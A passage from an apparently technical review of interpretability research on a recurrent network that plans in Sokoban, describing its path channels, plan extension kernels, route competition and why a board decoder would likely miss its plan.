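*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the same network but reads its plan without probes. The hidden state of each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the level with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high numbers mark future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

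Eight of the other channels mostly mark the locations of targets, boxes or the agent, and another eight represent the agent's next action. The researchers could not label the remaining 21.

They tested this division by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

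A map with one arrow per square can't represent both pushes when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. While a short-term channel is active for the first box's direction, a long-term channel can hold the second box's direction. After the first box has passed, the short-term channel for the second box's direction also becomes active.

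### How a path grows, fails or wins

The following level has one box (B) and one target (T). The two maps show different ways to push the box to the target. Each arrow marks a square from which the agent would push the box.

```
level              down first         right first
. . . . .          . . . . .          . . . . .
. B . . .          . ↓ . . .          . → → ↓ .
. . . . .          . ↓ . . .          . . . ↓ .
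. . . T .          . → → T .          . . . T .
```

Let R be the "box right" channel and D the "box down" channel, with x counting squares from the left and y from the top. A much simplified version of how the network updates R, without the LSTM's gates and most of the other channels, is:

R′(x, y) = a R(x − 1, y) + b R(x + 1, y) + c D(x, y − 1) − w D(x, y) + u(x, y)

The last term, u, comes mainly from the picture of the level. It is positive near the box and near the target, so it starts the path at both ends.

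The terms with a and b extend the path. If the agent will push the box right from one square, the box arrives on the next square, where the agent could push it right again. The term with a therefore copies activity from the square on the left. The term with b extends the path backwards from the target by copying activity from the square on the right. The sets of weights that do this are the plan extension kernels in the paper's title.

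The term with c allows turns, such as a box moving down and then right. Turns have smaller weights than straight moves, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

The network also stops the growth at walls and targets by adding negative values, which cancel the activity that would otherwise spread past them.

The same kernels remove a blocked route. If a route to the right runs into a wall, the negative value at the wall spreads back through the term with b, first to the square before the wall, then to the one before that. The route weakens from its far end towards the box, and another route can take its place.

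In the level above, both possible routes are active at first. The term with w settles the choice by making short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square. If "down" is slightly stronger at the box, it weakens "right", which then suppresses "down" less. The extension kernels spread the result along both routes until only one remains. In the paper's own example, the network settled the choice at the box during its second step, when a small bias in the weights towards "down" broke the tie. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels in a level of this kind, both routes stayed active.

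Two further results support this account. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let the network keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, counting the outer walls. Path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions also appeared in four other networks trained from different random weights.

Since two routes can be active together before the network settles on one, it does something closer to search than Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024. But it does not seem to score the routes by their outcomes. Paths grow only a few squares per tick, so the network usually settles on the shorter route because it connects first. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* compares the strength of a path to a value estimate and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues warned about.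 It also points out that path strength ignores the penalty for each step, so the network selects routes by a measure that differs harmlessly from its training reward. The label is debatable because Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimiser to represent its objective internally, and this network's tendency to choose short routes comes from how fast paths grow.

### What the account leaves unexplained

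The 21 unlabelled channels may do something useful, since erasing the memory of all the non-path channels made the network solve fewer levels. The researchers guess that the network estimates its future reward by counting the squares with an active path.

Competition between directions on one square explains how the network selects one route for a box over another. It doesn't obviously explain why the network assigns a box to a different target when another box needs the first one, as in the examples from Bush and colleagues. They also found that in some levels with no agent on the board, the network formed a plan and later lost it, and the reason is unknown. They conjecture that the network sometimes ignores a newly opened shortcut because it treats some routes as finished and stops working on them.

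### Why a board decoder would probably miss this plan

The DRC holds one map of directions laid over the current level. In the "down first" plan, the agent pushes the box four times. A network that represented the future as a series of boards would need to represent the box's position after each push.

These studies did not train a board decoder on the DRC, but the network's design suggests roughly what one would do. The network feeds the encoded level into every layer at every tick, and some channels mark where the objects are. A decoder trained to redraw the level would learn to use this information and would not need the arrows. It would probably draw the current level at every tick, whether the plan was good, bad or missing. An adversarial loss would not help, because the current level already looks real. Adding the board after the next move as a second target, as in the chess experiment,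 might train the decoder to use the next-action channels, but not the rest of the route.

A linear probe with 160 weights easily finds the same plan if its labels are directions for each square. The network's shape made the plan easier to find because the researchers knew where to look for information about a square. The network is also small enough for a person to inspect its 96 channels by hand, whereas the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 5,120. Sokoban has no opponent, so the network's plans usually match what happens, and its later play can provide the labels. In chess, an unexpected reply can make the rest of a plan irrelevant.

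Recurrence may be less important. In preliminary tests using probes, Bush and colleagues also found the same kind of map in a 24-layer convolutional network. Much like the chess network in the decoding experiment, this network has separate weights in each layer and no memory between moves. The probes' predictions of box pushes improved until about layer 10, and their predictions of the agent's moves improved until about layer 16, which suggests the network computes the pushes first.

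### Whether a map of directions is abstract

The DRC's plan specifies the exact squares of each route, so it is more detailed than a chess plan like "attack on the kingside". Leela's hidden states also specify the exact squares of some later moves.

Of the four meanings of "abstract", recoding fits best. The arrows mark where the agent will push a box rather than where the box will be, but anyone with the current level can follow them to work out each box's later positions. The plan may also omit some detail, because the probes for timed actions found little information about when each push will happen. A decoder that learned the code could therefore draw each box's route, but perhaps not the exact sequence of boards.
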